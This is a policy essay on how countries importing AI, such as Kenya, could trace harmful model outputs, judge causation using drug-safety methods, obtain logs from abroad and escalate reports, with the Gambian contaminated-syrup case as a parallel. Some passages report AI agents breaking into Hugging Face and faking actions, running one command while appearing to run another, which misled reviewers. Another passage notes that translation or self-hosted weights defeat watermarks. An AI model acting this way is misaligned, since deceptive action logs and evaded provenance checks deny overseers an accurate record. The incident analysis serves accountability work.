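*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains SynthID-Text, a watermarking method that Google uses in Gemini and on which Anthropic based its own. A model often has several good candidates for its next word. SynthID-Text uses a secret key to score each candidate, and the model is more likely to choose those with higher scores. The text reads normally, but someone with the key can check whether high-scoring words appear more often than chance would predict.

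A detector needs a long text to identify a watermark with confidence. Suppose the key favours half of all possible words, and the watermark raises their share of the text from 50% to 55%. In 20 words, that adds one favoured word to the expected ten, which could easily be luck. In 400 words, it adds 20 to the expected 200, twice the typical random variation of about 10.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. At a 1% false alarm rate, it detected 39% of 200-token passages and 56 to 59% of 400-token passages. It did little better than guessing on computer code, because code leaves less choice about what comes next. Rewording a text weakens its watermark, and translation removes it. A translated prescription would usually be too short to test, even if the nurse had kept the exact wording.

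The published version of SynthID-Text also does not record which version of a model wrote the text. Other watermarks can carry a short message, such as a version number. Each developer uses its own secret key, and there is no shared detector, so an official might have to ask every developer in turn. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says only selected users can access the company's detector for now. Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave the watermark out.

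### Records that would identify the model

Good records would be more reliable than any of these tests. An importing country could ask different bodies to require different records.

| Record | What it should contain | Who could require it |
|---|---|---|
| Label on each answer | Model, version, time and a reference number | Public bodies through their purchasing contracts, or a consumer protection agency |
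| Register of models | Which model, host and reseller each app used, with dates | Banking supervisor or health ministry |
| Deployer's log | Instructions, request, answer and any actions taken | The same regulators, with the data protection authority |
| Agent identifier | The agent's host and a code linked to the operator's account | Cyber agency, for agents that local organisations run |

The register would be the easiest place to start, because a clinic that changes its AI supplier twice a year would have to add only two lines. Officials could then use the date of a harmful answer to look up the model that gave it. A clinic cannot record a version change it does not know about, so its contract should require the supplier to announce changes.

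A label would help people who use a chatbot directly, because it would appear in their screenshots. But a relay can change the model name it returns. A digital signature would make such a change harder to hide. The developer would sign the answer and the model version with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. If the relay changed either one, the signature would no longer match.

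The European Commission's template for incident reports has fields for a system's EU database number, serial or batch number, and software version, according to Sidhu and colleagues. A provider can fill these in, but a patient probably can't. A public form could instead collect the app's name, the date and time, how the person paid, and a screenshot.

Full logs are more useful but more intrusive, since they may contain medical or financial details. A regulator could let organisations delete conversations after some months while keeping the record of models and versions for years. For agents, the log should also include the tools they used and any changes to their tasks or permissions.

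Agent identifiers would help victims who never used the model. After the Hugging Face breach, the public learned whose agent was responsible only when OpenAI came forward. If agents had to present an identifier to the systems they contacted, a hospital in Nairobi could send that identifier to the host and ask who was responsible. Criminals would omit or forge it, and an agent that had escaped its operator's control might not present one. Identifiers would therefore work best for accidents involving agents run by legitimate companies.

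A small country that cannot impose these duties on a foreign developer may still benefit from rules made elsewhere if developers find it simpler to offer the same product everywhere. United Nations University notes that Anthropic's marking applies to users worldwide, although the law behind it is European. If the EU required version labels on answers, people in Kenya might get them too.

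## Whether the model caused the harm

Suppose a woman in Kenya takes methotrexate for arthritis. Patients take this drug once a week because daily doses can kill them. For two months a nurse has given her four tablets a week. On 1 March she takes 48 tablets home and asks her clinic's Swahili chatbot how often to take them. Its answer is to take four every day. On 10 March she is in hospital with mouth sores and very few white blood cells, and she has 12 tablets left.

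The chatbot translates each question into English, adds the clinic's instructions, sends everything to an American model and translates the answer back. The clinic's records show which model it used. To blame the model, officials still have to show that it produced the wrong answer, that the answer led her to take the tablets daily, and that the daily tablets made her ill. If they are 80% sure of each step, given the steps before it, they are only 51% sure of all three (0.8³).

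Doctors have long used methods called causality assessment to judge whether a drug made a patient ill. With some changes, these methods can also help show whether a model caused a harm.

### How medicine judges a single case

The most widely used system comes from the WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, and is known as WHO-UMC. *The West Africa Lassa fever Consortium pre-positioned protocol*, the plan for a drug trial, and *Adverse Events Associated with the Clinical Use of Bee Venom* both reproduce its categories:

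- Certain: the timing fits, no disease or other drug can explain the event, the patient improved as expected after stopping the drug, and the event is medically specific. If necessary, it also came back when the patient took the drug again.
- Probable: the timing is reasonable, other explanations are unlikely, and the patient improved after stopping.
- Possible: the timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event.
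- Unlikely: the timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations.
- Conditional: the assessors are waiting for more data.
- Unassessable: the information is inadequate or contradictory, and nobody can add to it.

The other common method is the ten-question questionnaire in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto et al., 1981). Answers add or subtract points. A total of 9 or more rates the drug as a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 as "probable", 1 to 4 as "possible", and 0 or less as "doubtful". The table shows the methotrexate patient's scores and a rough equivalent of each question for the model.

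| Question | Score for methotrexate | Equivalent for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Are there already conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | Has the model made this mistake before? |
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | Did she start taking daily tablets only after the answer? |
| Did it improve after stopping the drug or giving an antidote? | +1 | Did the wrong answers stop when the clinic switched models? |
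| Did it return when she took the drug again? | 0 (nobody tried) | Does the same version repeat the mistake? |
| Could something else have caused it? | +2 (doctors ruled this out) | Could the instructions, the translation or a clinician have caused it? |
| Did it return with a placebo? | 0 (nobody tried) | Does a different model make the same mistake in the same software? |
| Did the drug reach a toxic level in her blood? | 0 (no result) | No close equivalent |
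| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | Is the mistake more common with longer or vaguer questions? |
| Had she reacted this way before? | 0 | Did an earlier version make the mistake? |
| Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 (blood count) | Is there a log or screenshot of the answer? |

Her total is 8, so methotrexate is the "probable" cause of her illness. But LiverTox, an American government guide to liver damage from drugs, lets assessors answer yes to the question about taking the drug again if the link is well known and a second exposure would be unethical. That would add two points and make her case "definite". The last column has no points because nobody has tested a scoring system for AI.

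According to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a reaction that returns when the patient restarts the drug is among the strongest evidence that the drug caused it. Improvement after the patient stops the drug is weaker evidence, because some illnesses come and go on their own and the patient may also have had other treatment.

Doctors rarely restart a suspected drug on purpose, because it could injure the patient again. *Suspected cutaneous adverse drug reactions reported with traditional medicines* examined reports from Asia in VigiBase. In 52.1% of them, the skin reaction eased after the patient stopped the medicine, but only ten (0.3%) described a reaction that returned when the patient restarted it. *Correlation versus Causation* looked at 226 cases of liver and bile duct problems in people taking flupirtine, a painkiller. Fifteen had restarted the drug,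 mostly without medical supervision. The problem came back or got worse in 13 of the 14 whose outcome was known.

A points system can also give too little weight to the fact that a harm did not return when the patient restarted the drug. *Drug induced pancreatitis* describes eight patients whose pancreas did not become inflamed again after they restarted the drug, but standard criteria rated the drug a "probable" cause in two of them. Naranjo's scale subtracts only one point for such a result.

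### How far assessors agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between assessors with a number called kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two assessors agree on 70% of cases and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

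Naranjo's team asked two doctors and four pharmacists to judge 63 published cases. Using only definitions of the four categories, pairs of assessors agreed on 41 to 57% of cases, with kappas of 0.21 to 0.37. Six weeks later they used the questionnaire on the same cases and agreed on 83 to 92%, with kappas of 0.69 to 0.86. They disagreed most about whether something else could have caused the event. Naranjo's team also points out that assessors can all agree and still be wrong.

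Other teams have had less success with questionnaires. LiverTox cites a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which two reviewers using Naranjo's scale agreed on only 45% of cases, with a kappa of 0.17. Using RUCAM, a scale designed for liver injury, they agreed on 72%, with a kappa of 0.71.

A South African study, *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017), compared WHO-UMC with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from Naranjo's questions. Four experienced assessors judged 48 hospital cases. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.61 with WHO-UMC, which relies on overall judgement, and 0.27 with the flowchart. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, the flowchart's developers reported a kappa of 0.43 on 37 published cases. One of Mouton's assessors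 favoured "probable", another "possible" and another "unlikely", whichever method they used. The assessors were also unsure how to apply the flowchart when the patient had died or a second drug might be responsible.

For *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (2017), a Brazilian study, Varallo, Planeta and colleagues had four judges use ten methods to assess whether drugs had caused the reactions in 44 hospital cases. They note that the verdict can depend on the method.

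An AI authority should expect at least as much disagreement, because a chatbot's answer passes through several companies' software and there are many other possible causes. It should record the assessor's answer to each question as well as the final category, so that a second assessor can see where their answers differ. The Spanish result also suggests that a checklist written for medical advice would work better than one that also covers loans and deepfakes.

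### Testing the chatbot

The number of tablets left is good evidence of when the patient started taking them. She has taken 36 of the 48, which is nine days' supply at four a day, so she probably started on the day she asked the chatbot. If only eight were left, she would have taken ten days' supply, and must have either started before she asked or taken extra tablets.

Officials then have to consider other possible causes. A clinician may have told her to take the tablets daily, or the pharmacy may have printed the wrong label. The clinic may have instructed the model to keep its answers so short that it left out the warning. The translation software may have turned "once a week" into "every day". The OECD's proposed reporting form allows for harms with more than one cause by including a question on whether the AI was the direct cause or a contributing factor, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

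If the clinic saved the English text, officials can check the translation in a minute. An English answer that said "once a week" would show that the error did not come from the American model. Without the English text, officials can repeat the question. This endangers nobody as long as no patient acts on the answers, whereas the equivalent test in medicine could kill the patient.

The best approach is to change one part at a time. In this invented example, officials asked each version the patient's question 200 times.

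| Version tested | Wrong answers in 200 |
|---|---|
| Original model, original translation software | 12 |
| Original model, human translator | 1 |
| Different model, original translation software | 11 |

The translation software probably caused the errors, because they almost disappear without it and continue with a different model. If the software made no difference, a gap as large as 12 to 1 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If switching models had also cut the errors to one, the software would probably be producing an unclear question that only the original model misreads, and both would have contributed.

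The clinic could also switch models and see whether the complaints stop, as a doctor might stop a drug to see whether a side effect goes away. If the clinic normally received two complaints a month about wrong doses and the switch changed nothing, it would still have a 14% chance of a month without any, and a 2% chance of two such months in a row. The complaints could also stop because staff check doses more carefully after a patient has been hospitalized.

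### Why a repeat test can miss the fault

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a good answer on one attempt and a dangerous one on the next. If a model gives the wrong dose 2% of the time, asking it ten times has only an 18% chance of producing the error. Officials would need to ask about 150 times for a 95% chance, and about 30,000 times if the error occurred once in 10,000 answers. If a developer asks the question five times and gets five good answers, that is little evidence that the model didn't give the dangerous one.

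Testers can often turn the randomness down to zero, but that tests a different setting from the one the patient used. Even then, the answers may vary, because the host's computers can calculate slightly differently depending on how busy they are.

The model also receives text that the patient never sees. The clinic can supply its own instructions, but the host may add others and keep them secret. The patient's earlier messages can also affect the answer. If she had mentioned another medicine that people take daily, the model might have confused the two. An official who types only her last question into a new conversation could get a correct answer every time.

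The version she used may also be gone. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so it could in principle run an old version again. Other hosts may have no copy or may refuse to run it. Under the WHO-UMC categories, officials would classify the case as "conditional" while they waited for the old version or a log, and could reclassify it as "unassessable" if the company had deleted both.

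### Getting evidence from abroad

If the clinic kept no log, any remaining log is abroad and may soon be deleted. In 2025 OpenAI by default kept text sent through its API, and the answers, for up to 30 days, and some customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Amazon's Bedrock, which hosts models from many developers, did not store conversations unless the customer turned logging on. Anthropic kept conversations for up to two years if it had flagged them for breaking its rules, but that would not cover a question about arthritis tablets, which breaks no rules.

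Once the postponed rules take effect, the EU AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Sidhu and colleagues explain that investigators also need to know about changes to safeguards and who approved those changes. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed eleven companies' public safety policies and found that only Microsoft's and Nvidia's described a way to trace a model's outputs in other organisations' products, though companies may do more than they publish.

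The clinic can get the log fastest by asking for it as a customer, ideally on the day it learns of the injury. It should also ask the host to preserve the log and identify the exact model version.

If the company refuses, the government can make a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, if it has one with the United States. Its justice ministry writes to the US Department of Justice, which reviews the request and asks an American court for an order. To obtain the content of messages, the requesting government generally has to show probable cause that they contain evidence of a crime. A 2013 US government review found that requests took about ten months on average. If the host deletes its logs after 30 days, this log would be gone about nine months before the order arrived.

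Countries that belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime can ask each other to preserve data while they prepare a full request. But these preservation requests and the treaties are both for criminal cases, so a medicines regulator investigating an honest mistake may be unable to use either.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 created a faster route by letting governments that have an agreement with the United States send orders directly to American companies. Agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia took effect in 2022 and 2024. The orders must concern serious crime and cannot target Americans. The United States must also first certify that the country's laws protect privacy and civil liberties. Many importing countries would struggle to meet that condition, and the overdose might not count as a serious crime.

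The patient may have a better chance than the government of getting evidence from the company. An American court can order a company in its district to provide evidence for a lawsuit abroad, though the judge can refuse. She can also consent to the release of her own messages, which removes one common legal objection.

EU regulators can demand much more. The AI Act lets the European Commission require documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself, through an API or other means, including source code access. It can appoint independent experts to do this and fine a developer that refuses. For high-risk systems, national authorities can also demand documentation and training data. After a serious incident, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. Kenya has none of these powers over an American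 developer and would have to ask the EU to share what it learned.

### What outside experts have been allowed to see

Some companies have voluntarily let outsiders investigate. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access.

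The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, read about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI, and questioned nine researchers. The transcripts included the agents' reasoning, which outsiders seldom see. The original plan was a two-day visit with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later provided a much broader set, which led the investigators to revise their report considerably. An importing country that received only a developer's first selection might reach the wrong conclusion without knowing it.

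The investigators could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, or run a repeat test on it, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, and their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

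Even complete logs might not have been reliable. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents faked actions by running one command while appearing to run another. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious examples, but could not rule out better-hidden ones. They also relied on one of the models involved in the attack to analyse the transcripts, using about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. They admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their editorial decisions.

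Some commenters on the forum LessWrong argued that *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* was not independent because OpenAI could edit it. Others thought it was much better than having only OpenAI's account. Both points seem fair. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, but this means CrowdStrike was not independent of OpenAI.

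METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency for AI incidents, similar to the boards that investigate transport accidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that OpenAI notified the EU of the breach, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. It recommends that laws require one for serious incidents and specify which data developers must preserve.

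For the clinic's case, officials would need far less than this: one conversation, the instructions the model received and a few hundred runs of the same version. The host could probably provide all of it in an afternoon. A rule entitling officials to this material would be more useful to Kenya than an occasional invitation to a company's offices.

### Acting on suspicion

Importing countries will often have to decide what to do before they have proof. The argument for acting on suspicion runs as follows:

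1. A model may be harming people in the country now.
2. The evidence that would settle the matter is abroad, and may take months to arrive or no longer exist.
3. If officials wait for proof, the harm may therefore continue for months or indefinitely.
4. Some measures cost little and are easy to reverse.
5. Officials should therefore take those measures once they have a reasonable suspicion.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is causing five overdoses a month. Waiting ten months for a log would allow ten overdoses on average (0.2 × 5 × 10). A notice telling patients to confirm every dose with a nurse has almost no downside, so a 20% chance is more than enough to justify it. Officials would need much stronger evidence to block a model that a million people use, because some of those people may have no doctor nearby and get mostly good advice from it.

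The main objection is that a government could easily invent a suspicion. It could produce a few screenshots and, just before an election, suspend a chatbot that criticises it, or it could restrict a foreign model to help a local competitor. The developer would struggle to disprove the accusation, because even 30,000 correct answers don't rule out a rarer fault.

The usual approach is to match the measure to the strength of the evidence, as drug regulators do. In 2013 the EU limited flupirtine to two weeks' use, with weekly liver tests, and in 2018 it withdrew the drug after studies showed that many doctors had ignored the limits. For AI, one "possible" case might justify a warning and a request for logs, while several "probable" cases might justify suspending the model's advice about doses.

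World Trade Organization rules on food safety let a country restrict a food provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but the country must seek more evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The rules don't cover chatbots, but a country could add a similar safeguard by publishing its reasons for a restriction and setting an expiry date. It could also agree to reconsider as soon as the developer provides the log, which would give developers a reason to cooperate. But developers might then keep more of everyone's conversations.

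Graded measures restrain an honest regulator better than a dishonest one. Even experts often disagree, and a dishonest regulator can exploit this by calling a weak case "probable". To guard against this, courts would need the power to examine the evidence and overturn the decision. Where they lack that power, the objection to blocking a model nationwide on suspicion is very strong, but the same objection is weak when the measure is a notice telling patients to check their dose with a nurse.

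## How a report reaches the developer and other countries

In September 2022 the health ministry of The Gambia, a West African country, told parents to stop giving their children paracetamol syrup. Children were dying of kidney failure and the ministry suspected a medicine, but it had no proof. No laboratory in the country could test drugs for poisons, so the ministry needed help from laboratories abroad. Someone then had to alert the manufacturer's regulator in India and any other country that might have the same medicine.

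Escalation means passing a report to a body with more power or information, at home or abroad. A country that suspects that a foreign AI model is causing harm would also have to escalate, but no organisation yet does for AI what the WHO did for The Gambia.

### Contaminated syrup in The Gambia

On 21 June 2022 a local importer, Atlantic Pharmaceuticals, brought in 50,000 bottles of four children's syrups made by Maiden Pharmaceuticals in India. Importers had to register every medicine with the Medicines Control Agency before bringing it in, but the health minister later announced that nobody had registered these syrups (Samateh, 2023). The importer's pharmacist had approved the purchase without checking the manufacturer's background.

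A kidney specialist at The Gambia's only teaching hospital noticed an unusual number of children with kidney failure and alerted the ministry on 26 July, according to *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues, 2025). The country did not routinely count such cases, so officials had no normal rate to compare them with.

Doctors first suspected dirty water because the country had just had its heaviest rains in over 15 years, and floods had submerged latrines and wells. Tests also found *E. coli*, and two stool samples contained a type that can damage the kidneys. According to Gainako's *MINISTER of HEALTH'S STATEMENT AT THE NATIONAL ASSEMBLY EXTRAORDINARY SESSION* (2022), the doctors changed their minds because many of the children had taken similar medicines, and a professor at the hospital had worked in Nigeria, where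 contaminated syrup had killed children before.

| Date in 2022 | Days after the hospital's alert | Event | Foreign help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | −35 | The syrups arrive | |
| 26 July | 0 | The hospital alerts the ministry | No |
| 23 August | 28 | The ministry asks the CDC, the American public health agency, for help | Requested |
| 7 September | 43 | The ministry tells the public to stop using paracetamol syrup | Yes, the WHO co-chaired the committee that advised this |
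| 16 September | 52 | The CDC's team arrives | Yes |
| 29 September | 65 | The WHO informs India's drug regulator | Yes |
| 4 October | 70 | The ministry suspends imports from Maiden and tells health workers to stop using its products | Yes, laboratory results |
| 5 October | 71 | The WHO issues a worldwide alert | Yes |
| 26 October | 92 | The recall has recovered 42,173 of the 50,000 bottles | Yes, from the WHO, UNICEF and others |

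Laboratory testing caused much of the delay. The official who managed the response told a parliamentary committee that results from the first toxicology samples, which were sent to Senegal, took over a month (Bojang, *AKI victims’ families not cooperative with investigators*). A laboratory in Ghana then found contaminants in two of nine samples but could not confirm them, partly because it had too little of one syrup left. Finally, tests in Switzerland found high levels of diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, which are used in antifreeze and brake fluid, in all four of Maiden's products.

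*Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023) reports 30 deaths by 12 August and 66 by 29 September. Faster tests could not have saved all 36 children who died between those dates, since some had probably already drunk the syrup. The ministry also waited four weeks before asking the CDC for help, and the CDC's team took another 24 days to arrive.

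Caregivers could give investigators only limited help. Of 26 caregivers, 14 could name the manufacturer of at least one medicine their child had taken, and eight of those 14 named the same company. Caregivers whose children had died were interviewed an average of 33 days after the death.

The ministry had acted before it had proof, and the minister says people criticised it for this. It was right to act, but the measure was imprecise. A second notice in mid-September covered promethazine syrup, which turned out to be the most contaminated of the four products. Neither notice named the other three, all cough and cold syrups.

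The outbreak was over by November, after 70 children had died. Health workers had gone from house to house to collect the bottles, but nearly 8,000 were still missing in late October. Families had presumably used many of them.

### What the WHO alert achieved

WHO's *Medical Product Alert N°6/2022* (2022) named the four products and the manufacturer, so other regulators could look them up at once. Two of them responded without having to test anything. South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA (2022), told the public five days later that none of the products was registered there, and Britain's regulator, the MHRA, warned anyone who had bought the syrups in The Gambia or through informal routes not to use them.

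The Gambian minister told parliament that the news had also led Indonesia to discover a similar outbreak, with 208 cases and 133 deaths so far. By the end of 2023 the WHO had issued further alerts about contaminated liquid medicines in South-East Asia, Europe, the Western Pacific, the Eastern Mediterranean and Africa, many of them about other manufacturers, according to IDDO's *Medical Product Alerts*. The Gambia is one of Africa's smallest countries, but its report seems to have prompted regulators elsewhere to look for a problem they had been missing.

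But the WHO could not order India to inspect a factory or make any country recall a medicine. Its alerts work because most countries have a regulator that reads and can act on them.

### India's response and the families' lawsuit

Indian authorities halted production at Maiden's factory in October 2022. According to DW, India's health ministry said that importing countries usually test such products themselves, and that Maiden had no licence to sell the four syrups in India. The Gambia had no laboratory to test the syrups, so each country had in effect left the checking to the other.

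In December India's drug regulator told the WHO that samples of Maiden's products met specifications, according to Reuters. The regulator wrote that the WHO had perhaps drawn a "premature deduction" and had ignored five requests for evidence linking the syrups to the deaths, Deccan Herald reports. An Indian expert committee then found no proof of a link.

India's complaint is not a good argument against quick alerts, because tests commissioned by the WHO had found that one syrup was 19% diethylene glycol by volume. India had tested control samples that Maiden kept at its own factory, so the results did not show what was in the bottles in The Gambia. The WHO told The Wire that it had given India all 23 of its test results. The assessment of individual deaths belonged to The Gambia, and the WHO could not release it without that government's permission. There was no public sign that India had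 asked The Gambia for it.

Later evidence supported the WHO. Bittaye and colleagues found that 37 of 63 children with kidney failure had taken at least one of the suspected syrups, compared with 16 of 258 children from the same villages who had stayed well. In July 2023 the ministry published the findings of a committee of local and international experts, which concluded that the contaminated medicines had caused the outbreak.

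The Gambian government punished those within its jurisdiction, permanently revoking the importer's licence and dismissing the head of the Medicines Control Agency. The Wire reports that a presidential task force also advised it to explore suing Maiden, the importer and the Indian government. Prosecution in India looked unlikely to achieve much. A critic of Indian drug regulation told Michigan Public (2023) that under a law passed that July, makers of substandard drugs could avoid jail by paying a fine of about $200.

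In July 2023, nineteen plaintiffs in The Gambia sued both Maiden and the importer, along with the Medicines Control Agency, the health ministry and the attorney general. The three state defendants did not appear when the trial opened that October, according to Africanews (2023). The families want 15 million dalasis (roughly $200,000) for each child and a declaration that the regulators failed in their duty. After the court combined several suits, there were 27 plaintiffs, according to Sambou's *High Court Allows Ministry of Health to Call Ex-Health Services Director*.

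Witnesses finished testifying in May 2026. Sambou's *Judge Sets Tight Deadlines for Final Briefs in AKI Children's Death Lawsuit* (2026) names lawyers for the families, the importer and the state, but none for Maiden. The court was due to receive the final written arguments on 31 July, according to The Point's *Court sets date for final brief adoption in AKI case* (2026). By early December, more than four years after the deaths, nobody had reported a judgment.

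### Where a country can send a report about an AI model

Suppose Kenya's health ministry learns that a chatbot has told three patients to take methotrexate every day instead of once a week. The model's developer is in California. The ministry could send a report to six main recipients, but few of them would have to act on it.

The clinic that deployed the chatbot is the quickest to reach. Any patient or nurse can complain to the clinic, which can switch the chatbot off or ask its supplier for the log. But the clinic may have something to hide, as did the Gambian importer that had approved unregistered syrups, so the ministry should not rely on it to pass the report on.

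Anyone can write to the developer through a feedback button, a support address or a programme for reporting security flaws. Only a few legal systems require the company to answer. OpenAI began withdrawing its GPT-4o update within days of release, but that followed loud public complaints. Developers rarely publish how many reports of harm they receive or what they do about them, so it's hard to say how they would treat an unpublicised complaint from Nairobi.

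National cyber emergency teams already have a working international network. Hundreds of them belong to FIRST, an association through which a Kenyan team can find its counterpart abroad. They also use shared colour labels to show how widely a recipient may pass a report on. Foreign teams have no duty to help, but they often do because they will need help themselves. This network would be the best route if an AI agent had broken into a Kenyan hospital's network, but these teams have little reason to deal with a wrong dose.

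The developer's home authority may have real power over the developer. California's Office of Emergency Services runs a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, does not require members of the public to live in California. It does not mention foreign governments either, so a Kenyan official could try the portal but could not insist that the state accept the report.

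The state must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. It must also ask people who use the portal why an incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the methotrexate error would not qualify. The law may not cover some models at all. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), though there are probably more now. Little is known about how often people use the portal. From 2027 the state must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

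California is still deciding how to apply and extend its rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in November. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices to affect AI governance worldwide. Importing countries could ask California now to accept and acknowledge reports from foreign governments.

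The US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, may be more useful for ordinary harms. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets it act on conduct in the United States that injures people abroad, share evidence with foreign agencies, and investigate on their behalf. The commission can decline to do any of this, and the law expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it. The methotrexate error would fall under its authority only if the developer had acted unfairly or misled people, for example by advertising the model as safe for medical advice.

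China's 2023 measures let users complain to the authorities about generative AI services, but they apply only to services in mainland China, so a Kenyan patient probably could not use them.

In the EU, anyone who believes that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority, which must take the complaint into account. The Act does not restrict this right to EU residents. A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model can also complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, and the developer's staff can report anonymously. A panel of independent experts can alert the office to a model that poses a concrete risk in the EU. A model that gives fatal advice in Nairobi may well do the same in Lisbon, so Kenya could send its evidence to these experts, although nobody would have to tell Kenya what happened next.

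Kenya's government could also contact the American government, or ask its embassy to request a meeting with the developer. Only governments can use this route, and neither the American government nor the developer has to act. Canada's ministers got OpenAI to provide a direct contact for police this way, but Canada is a large, rich market bordering the United States, where OpenAI is based.

The ministry should use several of these routes at once. Suppose each of four recipients has a 30% chance of acting within a month. If the ministry waited a month after writing to each one before writing to the next, it could take three months to reach the last. If it wrote to all four on the same day, there would be a 76% chance that at least one would act in the first month (1 − 0.7⁴), assuming that they decide independently.

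### What the international arrangements require

The WHO had several advantages in 2022. The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, require each government to keep a contact point that the WHO can reach at any hour and to notify the WHO of certain emergencies within 24 hours of assessing them. The WHO also looks for outbreaks itself, which helps when governments are slow. When contaminated syrup killed at least 20 children in India in 2025, the WHO identified clusters of illness on 30 September, eight days before India's regulator notified it, according to RAPS.

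No arrangement for AI comes close yet. The OECD's February 2025 reporting framework is a common form with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it. If Kenya and Peru both used it, their reports would be much easier to compare. But no country has to adopt it or send a completed form to anyone.

The international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including Kenya. The members have tested models together in several languages, including Swahili, so Kenya's officials know people at other institutes who could check a suspected fault. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that fits its work on how to test models. Its members have no duty to warn each other about incidents.

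In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be valuable in a crisis because it connects the two countries where most leading developers are based. A third country would have to persuade one of the two governments to raise its case.

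The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closest to a promise to share alerts. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories agreed to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadline, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). An importing country could join and ask the companies to define a serious incident broadly enough to cover a series of fatal doses.

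Two further arrangements have only been proposed. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" that would cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, as the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Most importing countries are not in the G20, so they would need others to argue for them. The UN would include everyone, and its Secretary-General, António Guterres, called in November for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

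Importing countries could propose three duties in these negotiations. Each government would name a contact point for AI incidents. Whoever received a report of serious harm would acknowledge it within a few days. A developer or regulator that confirmed a dangerous fault would tell every country where people used the model. Governments may find these duties easier to accept than shared limits on risk, because the duties would not require them to agree on how dangerous AI is.

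A public alert system would be harder to agree on. The WHO could name Maiden's syrups without making them more dangerous, and a warning about methotrexate doses would be similarly safe to publish. But an alert about a way around a model's safeguards could teach people to use it. Governments would need to warn each other privately about such faults and give the developer time to fix the model before they told the public.

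### The case for relying on other regulators

A country that sends a report abroad still has to judge the reply. It can build the expertise to do so itself, or it can use another regulator's assessment to help it decide, which is called reliance. The WHO's guidance on medicines stresses that a regulator that relies on another still makes the decision and remains responsible for it.

Reliance makes good use of scarce experts. When the WHO has assessed a medicine, it can share its full reports with national regulators that agree to decide on the medicine within 90 days. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia have divided up the work of assessing medicines since 2013, and other countries in southern Africa later joined them. The South African and British responses to the Gambian alert also show that a regulator can act quickly on tests someone else ran.

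The argument is strongest for tests that an importing country could not run itself. The European Commission can inspect a model's source code, and the UK AI Security Institute measures how well leading models can hack. If a model can break into a company's network in a British test, Kenya does not need to repeat the test.

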